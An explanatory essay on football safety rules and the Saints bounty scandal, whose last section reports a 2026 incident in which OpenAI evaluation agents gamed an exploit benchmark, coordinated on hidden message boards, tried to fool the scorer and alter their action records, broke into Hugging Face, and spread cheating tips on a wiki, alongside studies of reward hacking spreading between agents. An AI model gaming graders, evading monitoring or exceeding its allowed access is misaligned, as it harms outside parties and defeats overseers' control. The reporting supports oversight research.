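The most impressive safety result in American football came from a rule that the NFL did not write. Better helmets and face masks in the 1960s and 1970s made it less painful to hit an opponent head first, so more players did it, and spinal cord injuries in the neck became more common. In a head-first collision with the neck slightly bent, the force runs straight down the spine. The CDC's *Football-Related Spinal Cord Injuries Among High School Players* gives a rate of 0.7 of these injuries per 100,000 players for 1959–1963 and 1.6 for 1971–1975.

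Joseph Torg and his colleagues collected these cases in a national registry. Their 1975 study linked spearing, or using the helmet to butt or ram an opponent, to 52 percent of the school and college injuries that had caused permanent paralysis since 1971, as Education Week (1986) reported. The national bodies for school and college football banned spearing for the 1976 season, and the NFL did the same three years later.

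| Measure | 1976 | 1984 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries causing permanent quadriplegia | 34 | 5 | 85% |
| Neck fractures and dislocations | 110 | 42 | 62% |
| High school quadriplegia per 100,000 players | 2.2 | 0.4 | 82% |

Torg's group had no comparison group of players who kept the old rules, so other changes, such as better coaching, may explain part of the decline. Measuring from 1976 also exaggerates the decline, because the injury rate was unusually high that year. But even compared with the 1971–1975 average of 1.6, a rate of 0.4 would be a fall of three quarters. The ban targeted one known mechanism, and the injury that mechanism causes became much rarer. This is better evidence than the newspaper death counts provide for the 1906 rules.

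The improvement lasted. *Catastrophic Cervical Spine Injuries in High School and College Football Players* (Boden, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2006) reports 76 cases of quadriplegia between 1989 and 2002, or about six a year among more than a million players. Spear tackling by defenders was still the main cause, so the ban had made it rarer without ending it. Enforcement was part of the difficulty. Until 2005, when the rules committee removed any reference to "intent" from the rule, college officials had to judge what a player meant to do (NCAA, 2010).

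### Targeting fouls in college football

In 2008 the NCAA banned targeting, which means making forcible contact with the crown of the helmet, or hitting a defenceless opponent's head or neck. Since 2013 a player who does it has also faced ejection from the game. To find out how dangerous these hits were, Aukerman and colleagues counted the concussions that team doctors diagnosed on each kind of play in every game from 2016 to 2019 in the Pac-12, a conference of western universities.

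| Kind of play | Plays | Concussions | Per 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials called targeting | 141 | 15 | 106.4 |
| All other plays | 68,529 | 198 | 2.9 |

The risk was 36.9 times as high on a targeting play (95 percent confidence interval, 22.4 to 60.7). For the 85 calls that officials upheld after watching the replay, the risk was 49 times as high.

These ratios show that the rule picks out dangerous hits, but not that it prevents them. Aukerman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from before 2008 and did not test whether the foul deters players. Officials may also be more likely to throw a flag when a player stays down, which would inflate the ratios. Targeting plays accounted for only 15 of the 213 concussions, or 7 percent, so preventing all of them would have reduced the total only modestly. The rule may have prevented more concussions than that, however, because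 these counts don't include hits it had already deterred.

### Kickoffs

At a kickoff, players from both teams run a long way towards each other and collide at speed. The Ivy League (2018), a conference of eight private universities, reported that kickoffs made up 5.8 percent of plays but 23.4 percent of concussions in its games. After seeing these figures, the coaches proposed an experiment. From 2016, teams kicked from the 40-yard line instead of the 35 so that more kicks would reach the end zone, where the receiver can down the ball for a touchback, so nobody has to tackle him.

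Players had already been hurt, but the coaches acted without a famous injury or public scandal to force them. The universities' presidents had ordered a review of concussions in 2010, and the number of ordinary injuries was reason enough to act. Making rules this way is better than waiting for an injury like Stingley's.

Douglas Wiebe, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues compared the three seasons before the change in kickoff rules with the two after it. The Los Angeles Times' *After a small change in kickoff rules* (2018) gives their counts.

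| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Kickoffs ending in a touchback | 17.9% | 48% |
| Concussions on kickoffs | 26 in 2,379 | 3 in 1,467 |
| Rate per 1,000 kickoffs | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Concussions on other plays | 100 in 39,107 | 30 in 25,526 |
| Rate per 1,000 other plays | 2.56 | 1.18 |

Other plays had become safer too, so Wiebe's team could not attribute the whole improvement to the new rule. They used difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the change on other plays from the change on kickoffs. Concussions fell by 8.9 per 1,000 kickoffs and by 1.4 per 1,000 other plays, a net reduction of 7.5 per 1,000 kickoffs. Penn Medicine's news release gave a fall of 68.8 percent, which is close to this net reduction as a share of the old kickoff rate. The raw fall in the kickoff rate was 81 percent.

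The subtraction assumes that, without the rule, the kickoff rate would have fallen by the same *number* of concussions per 1,000 plays as the rate on other plays. The rate on other plays fell 54 percent. If the kickoff rate had fallen by the same *proportion*, it would have dropped from 10.9 to about 5.0 without the rule. The rule would then account only for the remaining drop to 2.0, or about 3 per 1,000. That would mean roughly seven expected concussions in the two later seasons, compared with three actual ones, a difference small enough that chance could explain part of it.

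The second assumption matters because the Ivy League's coaches also banned tackling in practice during the season in 2016. Wiebe's team doubted that this would affect kickoffs more than other plays. But if it made players better tacklers on every play, it would have prevented the most concussions per play on kickoffs, where the risk was highest. Aita and colleagues found that Dartmouth, which had stopped tackling in practice in 2010, used several high-risk tackling techniques less often than the rest of the league in 2016. Dartmouth's coaching could also explain this, since teams were not randomly assigned to practise without tackling. The kickoff rule very probably helped, because players are unlikely to be hurt on a play without a tackle, but its exact effect is uncertain.

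In 2024 the NFL introduced a kickoff format intended to keep the return but remove the run-up. The kicking team, apart from the kicker, lines up at the receiving team's 40-yard line, and most of the receiving team stands only five to ten yards away. Play begins when a returner catches the ball or it lands. That season, returns rose by 57 percent and the concussion rate on kickoffs was 43 percent below the 2021–2023 average, according to the NFL. FootballScoop's *NFL data says concussions hit a record low this past year* reports that concussions from all games and practices fell to 182, compared with a recent average of 211. But researchers outside the league, using game records and weekly injury reports, found more kickoff injuries overall than in the previous two seasons and no clear change in concussions.

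For 2025, the clubs sought still more returns by moving the starting point after a touchback from the 30-yard line to the 35, which gave the kicking team a reason to avoid touchbacks. The share of kicks returned rose from 33 to 74 percent, and concussions on kickoffs rose from eight to 35. NBC Sports' *The latest tweak to the kickoff has dramatically increased the concussion rate* describes the increase as unsurprising, because the league had spent years making kickoffs safer by reducing their number.

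In its defence, the league says the concussion rate was still lower than under the old kickoff, though higher than on plays from the line of scrimmage, according to Bleacher Report. The NFL's *2025 Season Key Takeaways* (2026) adds that the number of games missed through injury did not rise. Both claims may be true, but extra returns do not account for the whole increase in concussions. The return rate slightly more than doubled while concussions more than quadrupled, so the risk on each return seems to have roughly doubled, although the starting figure of eight concussions is small. The clubs had a safer kickoff in 2024 and gave up some of that safety for a more exciting play.

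### Did injuries move from the head to the knee?

A defender who risks a penalty for hitting high may hit low instead. Players have long worried about this, and some tell researchers that they fear a leg injury more than a concussion. If the worry is right, rules against high hits have replaced some head injuries with leg injuries.

*Increasing Lower Extremity Injury Rates Across the 2009-2010 to 2014-2015 Seasons* (Westermann, Kerr and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence that players were hitting opponents lower. It uses injury reports from 68 college programmes to compare the first three seasons with the last three, during which the NCAA added ejection to the penalty for targeting. Leg injuries in games rose by 15 percent, from 20.45 to 23.55 per 1,000 player appearances. Leg injuries from contact with another player rose by 19 percent, while those from overuse or without contact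 did not rise, as one would expect if opponents were hitting lower.

Other results in the same paper make the explanation less convincing. Concussions rose by 34 percent, although a shift from head to knee should have reduced them. Westermann and colleagues suggest that better diagnosis may explain that increase. Injuries to the rest of the body also rose, by 13 percent, which looks more like a general increase in contact injuries or in reporting than a move towards the legs. Leg injuries from tackling or being tackled did not change significantly. The study also includes no seasons from before the targeting rule, which dates from 2008.

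The professional figures are more favourable to the rules. Gornall, Truscott and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Use of In-Game Rule Changes as a Primary Prevention Approach*, reviewed 47 studies of rule changes in seven sports. One of those studies, by Baker and colleagues, found that the NFL's concussion rate after the 2018 helmet rule was 0.60 times the earlier rate. The rate of all leg injuries barely changed (a ratio of 0.97), while the rate of severe leg injuries may have risen (1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.33). Aukerman and colleagues caution that better helmets, player education and the kickoff changes of the same period could also have reduced concussions.

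On this evidence, a large shift from head injuries to knee injuries is unlikely in the NFL and unproven in college football, but a small rise in serious leg injuries is still possible. The league can also act against low hits directly. After it banned the last forms of the chop block in 2016, the rate of knee injuries fell by 16 percent, according to another study in Gornall and colleagues' review.

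## The New Orleans Saints' payments for injuring opponents, 2009 to 2012

The New Orleans Saints' bounties are football's clearest case of a paid incentive to harm, but they fit badly with the claim that rules come only after harm. The NFL had banned payments for injuring opponents before the Saints' defenders began collecting them in 2009. The league struggled to find out who was breaking the ban, and for many years it had punished offenders lightly or not at all.

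### How the pool worked

Gregg Williams joined the Saints in 2009 as defensive coordinator, the coach who runs the defence. The head coach, Sean Payton, told him to make it "nasty". Williams set up a pool of cash with help from some of the players. According to the league's findings of March 21, 2012, which the Saints published on their website, most of the money came from players' donations and from fines they paid for mental errors, loafing and penalties. Williams occasionally added his own money. Investigators found no club money in the pool.

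According to the league's first announcement, reprinted in NBC Sports' *The full statement from the league on the Saints' bounty program*, players earned $1,000 for a "cart-off", in which an opponent had to be helped off the field, and $1,500 for a "knockout", in which he could not return to the game. These rates doubled or tripled in the playoffs. The pool also rewarded interceptions and fumble recoveries. Between 22 and 27 defenders contributed over three seasons, and the pool may have held $50,000 or more at its height. Williams kept the records, decided who had earned what and handed out the cash in envelopes.

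The league found that some bounties targeted specific quarterbacks: Brett Favre, Kurt Warner, Aaron Rodgers and Cam Newton. The largest was on Favre, whose Minnesota Vikings played the Saints in January 2010 for a place in the Super Bowl. Jonathan Vilma, a captain of the Saints' defence, allegedly offered $10,000 to any teammate who knocked Favre out of the game, and Williams admitted offering $5,000. MPR News' *Goodell hears bounty appeals from players* (2012) reports that the league put the total at $35,000 or more.

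Williams later testified that he had often told players it was acceptable to try to knock opponents out, because the Saints would then face backups instead of starters. Princeton's coaches had taught the same thing in 1905. The team gained more from an injury than the player who caused it did. The league fined Saints defenders $30,000 for four illegal hits in the Vikings game, an average of $7,500 each, while a player received $4,500 for a knockout at triple rates. A player who drew a fine would therefore usually lose money, and the coaches' approval was probably worth more to him than the cash. The coaches had chosen what to reward, as a developer does when it trains an AI agent on test scores. They made their preference plain after the playoff win over Warner's team, when they showed the defence a slide of Warner lying on the ground, with a caption celebrating one quarterback down and two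 to go.

Several people above Williams knew something about the payments. Joe Vitt, the assistant head coach, was assigned to monitor Williams and saw him hand out envelopes. Payton claimed to know nothing of the programme, but he had received an email in 2011 in which an associate pledged $5,000 "on Rogers", which he told investigators meant a bounty on Aaron Rodgers. *Evasiveness of Saints GM, coach detailed in league summary* (Wyche, 2012) identifies the associate as Mike Ornstein, a marketing agent with a criminal conviction. The general manager, Mickey Loomis, knew of the allegations by February 2010. The league found no evidence that the owner, Tom Benson, knew about the pool.

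### A ban with small penalties

The NFL's constitution, the standard player contract and the league's agreement with the players' union all prohibited these payments, according to the *NFL statement text on Saints bounty penalties* (2012). The commissioner also sent every club a yearly memo about such payments. The 2011 memo barred any award for a player's performance against a particular opponent or for on-field misconduct, such as injuring opponents.

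*In the Matter of New Orleans Saints Pay-for-Performance / "Bounty"* is the fullest account of how the league had applied the ban. It was written by Paul Tagliabue, the former commissioner who heard the Saints players' final appeal. Tagliabue (2012) explains that parts of the ban were decades old, used terms with no clear modern meaning and dealt mainly with payments by clubs. In 1997 a league spokesman reportedly approved a Green Bay Packers pool called "Smash4Cash", provided that players used their own money, kept the sums modest and did not reward illegal hits. By 2007 the league had explicitly told players that they could not pay each other. But when it caught the Packers and the New England Patriots running pools in 2007 and 2008, it fined each club $25,000 or less and punished no players.

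A defender could honestly have thought the league allowed a small prize for an interception, but it is much harder to believe that anyone thought it allowed $1,000 for a "cart-off", a hit after which an opponent had to be carried off the field.

Allegations of bounties for injuries also went back decades. *Bounty system probe is well-worn territory for NFL* (2012) lists four earlier cases. In 1985 the league fined a Chicago Bears linebacker $2,000 for a hit on a quarterback, after a teammate had mentioned rewards for knocking quarterbacks out. In 2008 a Baltimore Ravens player spoke on the radio of a bounty on two Pittsburgh players, then said he had misspoken, and the league punished nobody. His former coach, Brian Billick, said that every team did it and that talking about it in public was foolish.

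The most famous case is the "Bounty Bowl", a 1989 Thanksgiving Day game between the Philadelphia Eagles and the Dallas Cowboys. Deseret News' *NFL rules Eagles didn't try to injure Cowboys* (1989) reports that the Cowboys accused the Eagles of offering $500 for knocking out the quarterback Troy Aikman and $200 for the kicker Luis Zendejas, whom the Eagles had released earlier that season. An Eagles linebacker knocked Zendejas down on a kickoff. Zendejas said that two Eagles players and an assistant coach had warned him beforehand that there was a bounty on him, and that he had taped a phone call with the coach. The players admitted telling him to be on his guard but denied mentioning a bounty.

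According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Zendejas hoped that one of his former teammates would speak up, but they had told him they feared reprisals from their head coach, Buddy Ryan. None of them spoke up. Fifteen days after the game, the league announced that its commissioner, Tagliabue, had found no proof of such a scheme, and it promised severe sanctions if anyone ever proved one. Some Eagles players and coaches wore T-shirts that read "Buddy's Bounty Hunters" as they prepared for the rematch.

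It is hard to tell how common bounties were, because players used the same words for very different things. In MPR News' *NFL bounties amount to incentive system run amok* (2012), a former Houston Oilers linebacker recalls collecting about $500 from a players' fund for a big hit, which does not necessarily cause an injury. But theScore's *Childress denies claim '08 Vikings ran bounty system* quotes a former Viking who said that his coaches started a pot for hurting "someone special". Their head coach, Brad Childress, denied it. The league looked into other clubs in 2012 and said it had found no evidence that they rewarded injuries.

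### The stalled inquiry

Childress was the first to complain about the Saints. By the league's account, reported in CBS Sports' *Former DT Jimmy Kennedy rips NFL for saying he's Bountygate whistle-blower*, Vikings lineman Jimmy Kennedy told Childress of a $10,000 bounty on Favre and named Saints lineman Anthony Hargrove as the source. Kennedy called this a lie and said he had told the NFL he knew nothing about any bounty. The league had earlier announced that its first witness, whom it did not name, had retracted the allegation. By either account, the league's investigators had an accusation in 2010 that nobody was willing to support.

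The Saints' coaches hid the payments from the league. Payton told his assistants to get their "ducks in a row" before their interviews. Mike Cerullo, a defensive assistant, deleted the slides about payouts from a club computer, and Williams ordered documents destroyed, as he later confirmed to Tagliabue. Williams and Vitt then denied everything.

Hargrove said in a sworn statement that the coaches called him in that February and told him to "play dumb", according to CBS News' *Ex-Saint*. *Saints' Williams allegedly told Hargrove to play dumb* (2012) recounts that Williams assured him the matter would blow over if they all kept to the same story, and that Williams asked him a week after the interview whether he had done so. Hargrove had kept to the story. Loomis promised the league that no bounty programme would operate but took no effective steps to find or stop one, and the pool ran for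 two more seasons.

On November 2, 2011, Cerullo, whom the Saints had fired after the 2009 season, emailed the NFL's spokesman. He wrote that he had been in the "cover up meetings", had proof Vitt had lied, and feared he would never coach in the NFL again if he told the truth. *Jonathan Vilma's court brief includes ex-coach's email* (Associated Press, 2012) reports Vilma's view that Cerullo wanted revenge. He may well have, but the league did not have to rely on his word alone. It reopened the case late that season, citing credible new information. It reviewed about 18,000 documents and hired forensic experts to authenticate the important ones. Williams and Vitt now admitted that they had misled investigators in 2010.

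### The penalties and the appeal

On March 21, 2012, the commissioner, Roger Goodell, suspended Payton for the whole season and Williams indefinitely. He suspended Loomis for eight games and fined him $500,000, and suspended Vitt for six games and fined him $100,000. He also fined the club $500,000 and took away its second-round picks in the next two drafts of college players. The club's fine was at least 20 times what the Packers or the Patriots had paid.

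Goodell said the penalties were severe because players had been targeted for injury, coaches had been involved and the denials had lasted three years. He also had other reasons to look strict, since hundreds of former players were by then suing the league over concussions and Congress had criticised him over head injuries in 2009. The league gave every club until the end of March to certify that it had no bounty programme.

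In September, an appeals panel threw out the players' first suspensions because part of the case concerned undisclosed pay, and Goodell might not have had the authority to rule on that under the union agreement. He issued new suspensions in October on narrower grounds, then appointed Tagliabue to hear the next appeal, though the players initially objected.

| Player | May 2012 | October 2012 | December 2012 |
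|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Vilma | Full season | Full season | None |
| Anthony Hargrove | 8 games | 7 games | None |
| Will Smith | 4 games | 4 games | None |
| Scott Fujita | 3 games | 1 game | None |

On December 11 Tagliabue upheld Goodell's factual findings about all four players but cancelled their suspensions. His main reason was that the coaches had "contaminated" the whole case. They had designed the programme, run the meetings and ordered the lies, and a player with a short and insecure career could hardly refuse them.

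Tagliabue's other reasons concerned consistency. About two dozen defenders had taken part in the pool, and many had done much the same as Smith without being suspended. Fujita had only offered teammates money for plays such as sacks and interceptions, for which the league normally fined the club. It was unclear what investigators had asked Hargrove, so he may not have lied, and if he had, it was on his coaches' instructions. Tagliabue could not recall the league ever suspending a player merely for a false denial. Goodell was punishing Vilma for words at a meeting, although the league had suspended no Saints player for a hit in the game that followed.

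Goodell said that he "fundamentally disagrees" with letting the players off, according to the South China Morning Post's *Goodell disagrees with Tagliabue's non-discipline decision in New Orleans Saints bounty scandal*. His objection has some force, because players put in most of the money and a pool needs players willing to collect from it. But the league had taught them for years that pools were a minor matter for the club, and it would have been unfair to punish four of them because the league had changed its mind.

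### Did anyone collect money for an injury?

The players denied meaning to hurt anyone. Smith said cart-off money was for hits that knocked the wind out of an opponent for a play or two. Goodell did not believe this, and Tagliabue agreed that the payments encouraged injury, whatever the players called them.

Vilma denied offering a bounty on Favre. Vitt supported him, but had already admitted that he "fabricated the truth" in 2010. Williams and Cerullo both swore that Vilma had made the offer, though Cerullo conceded that his notes of the pledges were partly wrong. Ornstein, whom the league had cited as further support, said he had never corroborated the $10,000 offer, according to *Jonathan Vilma questions why NFL should be trusted* (2012). The players' lawyers had their first chance to cross-examine Williams and Cerullo at Tagliabue's hearing, and Tagliabue found more than enough evidence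 that Vilma had made the offer.

The league concluded that Saints players had accepted money for cart-offs and knockouts over three seasons. It checked game film to confirm that opponents were hurt on plays the coaches' documents singled out. For the Vikings game, Tagliabue found no evidence that anybody received bounty money, or that Vilma had $10,000 to give. The case for routine payments is therefore strong, but the bounty on Favre may have been only a promise. Nobody proved that a particular defender tried to injure a particular opponent for money.

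### Were the Saints' opponents hurt more often?

Penalties are the best evidence that the Saints played more dangerously. *In bounty seasons, Saints among NFL's most violent*, Podkul's March 2012 analysis for Reuters, counted defensive flags for unnecessary roughness, roughing the passer, personal fouls and disqualifications in the 2011 season.

| 2011 regular season | Saints | League average |
|---|---|---|
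| Violent penalties | 17 | 9 |
| Share of all defensive penalties | 37% | 21% |
| Per 100 defensive plays | 1.6 | 0.84 |

If violent penalties occurred at random at the average rate, a team would draw 17 or more in only about one season in 90. But teams differ in style for many reasons. The Oakland Raiders had 18 violent penalties that year with no bounty scandal. The teams Williams coached from 2006 until he joined the Saints did not have an unusual number of them, although players said he had run a similar scheme at one of those teams, Washington. The pool may have made the Saints rougher, or a coach who wanted a nasty defence may have got one mostly by other means.

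Penalties do not measure injuries, and the Saints had fewer injured opponents per game than other teams did. In an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times in July 2012, the economists Kevin Hassett and Stan Veuger counted the opponents listed as injured in the week after each game. The Big Lead's *The New Orleans Saints Injured Fewer Players Than NFL Average* quotes their averages of 3.2 injured opponents per game for the Saints over the three seasons and 3.8 for other teams. The gap was widest in 2009 (2.8 against 3.8) and almost disappeared in 2010 (3.5 against 3.6).

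This measure would miss much of what the pool paid for. A player who left on a cart and recovered within days might not appear in the next week's injury report. In *The Saints' bounty program*, a pair of letters to the newspaper, Victoroff, a physician who directed an NFL neurological programme, adds that players hide injuries when they can. Graham points out in the other letter that a count of whole teams would hardly register bounties aimed mostly at quarterbacks. Counts also differ between sources. Bleacher Report's *Are NFL Player Injuries Up, or Has Reporting Just Improved* lists 73 injuries to opponents of the 2011 Saints, the 11th most of 32 teams. That is 4.6 per game over 16 games, well above the 3.3 that Hassett and Veuger found for the same season.

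A better test would use game film to compare hits on the players the Saints named with other teams' hits on similar players. Without that comparison, the pool's effect on injuries is unknown. The league could act anyway because its rule forbade the payments whether or not anyone got hurt.

### Nearly three years

The NFL had clear authority over the Saints. Goodell could suspend a head coach for a year and take away draft picks without a vote by the other clubs. Even so, the first penalties came 26 months after the Vikings game, and the last appeal ended nearly three years after the complaint, though Tagliabue thought the process should have taken weeks.

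Tagliabue blamed the obstruction, but he also thought strict enforcement by itself had backfired, because people who expect sudden, selective punishment will lie and destroy evidence. He preferred the way an earlier commissioner, Pete Rozelle, had dealt with steroids in the late 1980s. Rozelle announced the penalties, gave players a year without suspensions, and then enforced the rule. For bounties, Tagliabue suggested a limited period in which people could describe what their teams were doing without being punished.

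That might have helped with Hargrove, who had more to fear from his coaches than from the league's questions. It would have helped less with Cerullo, who worried that no club would hire a coach who had told the truth.

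## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of the agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, although nobody had told them to. Unlike the Saints' coaches, who rewarded injuries because they wanted them, OpenAI did not want to cause harm. The attack is the closest the AI industry has come to the injury in the football argument, though people disagree about whether it counts as one.

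### A test with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. It gave the agents no internet access and intended to keep them apart from one another. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

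Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the main message board to an agent with an impossible task. On July 8, this agent found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, had joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

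The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and by the afternoon of July 11 roughly 700 agents were taking part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

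The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score. In the New Orleans Saints' bounty scheme, by contrast, defenders were paid in cash.

OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online. Both explanations could be true, since agents recorded several reasons for joining, but the investigators' explanation better explains why many agents kept attacking days after they had the right flag.

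In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was not allowed. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another paused until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and treated that as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They aimed their tampering at the automatic scorer.

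OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded its safeguards and its own response, and could remove confidential material. The investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that a fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. These limits give little reason to doubt the main findings, but OpenAI remains the main source of evidence about its own mistakes.

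### The warnings before the attack

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI's repairs wipe the message board, and testing resumes |
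| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI finds agents inside its own systems, connects them to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert, and the other dates come from OpenAI. The company had three warnings in about six weeks. It repaired the damaged service, but it did not stop the tests for long or find out what the agents were doing with the message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. If so, the failure was poor communication inside the company, which competition need not have caused.

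Still, the incident supports the pessimistic half of the football argument, that warnings alone change little. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

OpenAI had not disclosed at least one of those incidents. In early September outside researchers reported roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). The next day OpenAI acknowledged the omission and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour by its agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

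On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the agents used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data, and that they accessed only public information. Researchers at the AI lab Transluce and elsewhere also found a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site, to which agents had sent more than 200,000 requests on one day in June (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). They found no case of agents obtaining anything that was not already public.

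Those agents do not seem to have had a hacking task. Their requests match a question from a web-search test about which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment. A safety rule that covered only hacking tests would not have applied to them.

### How a score can reward cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the agent's behaviour more likely if the score was high. The grader can score only what its designers thought to check. If a programming task comes with ten tests, an agent that writes a working program passes all ten, and so does an agent that finds the expected answers and copies them. Training then strengthens both kinds of behaviour, the second of which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI later reviewed a training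 run that had contributed to the model behind the attack and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it.

A model might learn only particular tricks this way, or it might learn to pursue whatever its grader seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise.

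The earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The size of the trend varied between tasks, and a finished product would have had safety training. But developers also run unfinished models as agents, as OpenAI did in July.

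Other agents can make the problem worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with one faulty test that they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Some agents worked alone, and others could open a record of their teammates' submissions.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
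|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The instructions forbade the trick in every case. The models did not all behave alike, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This suggests training can prevent the behaviour, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

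In both these experiments and the Hugging Face incident, the agents faced a task that they could not pass honestly. But the Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to reject their cheat, so approval cannot have spread it. Vaid's second explanation, that a teammate's cheat supplies a method that works, fits the incident better. Objections from other agents may also have come too late. In Vaid's experiments, the cheating rate after a single warning from an honest agent was 20 percent when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted and 82 percent when it did.

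In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams often acted less safely than a single agent. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. More encouragingly, naming one agent as safety lead helped, though group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably do so.

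A leader without that job may do the opposite. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a coordinator that helped organise the cheating. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Gregg Williams led the Saints' defence in much the same way.

### What OpenAI gained by leaving out

In the football argument, dangerous conduct gives a competitor an advantage. The break-in gave OpenAI no advantage, though skipping a precaution may have. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

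A company has a good reason to remove some safeguards from a test like this, because the test cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which would not affect the measurement. OpenAI does not explain the gap in monitoring, and a mistake is as plausible as haste. Either way, the incident resembles the example of the five companies, in which a developer saves the cost of a safety step and somebody else suffers the loss.

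### Who had authority over the test

OpenAI already had legal obligations before the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a binding agreement with the company in 2025 when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. State laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances also applied. But California had no equivalent of football's officials, who watch every play. No outsider was supervising the test, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack.

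A compulsory test before release would not have filled this gap, because the attack happened during a test and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind it. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, wrongly says that OpenAI had released the model. To prevent a similar attack, a rule would have to cover what developers do with models inside the company.

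Having an independent body run the tests would not be enough either. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents during evaluations run by outside organizations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. Even the simple precaution of keeping agents off the internet proved difficult, since OpenAI thought it had cut these agents off.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. Staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also training agents to recognise a broken task and stop.

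No new law required these changes, and OpenAI says they caused significant costs and delays. They are evidence that a company can restrain itself even if its competitors don't, at least after a public embarrassment. But OpenAI wrote the rules itself and can relax them when the attention fades.

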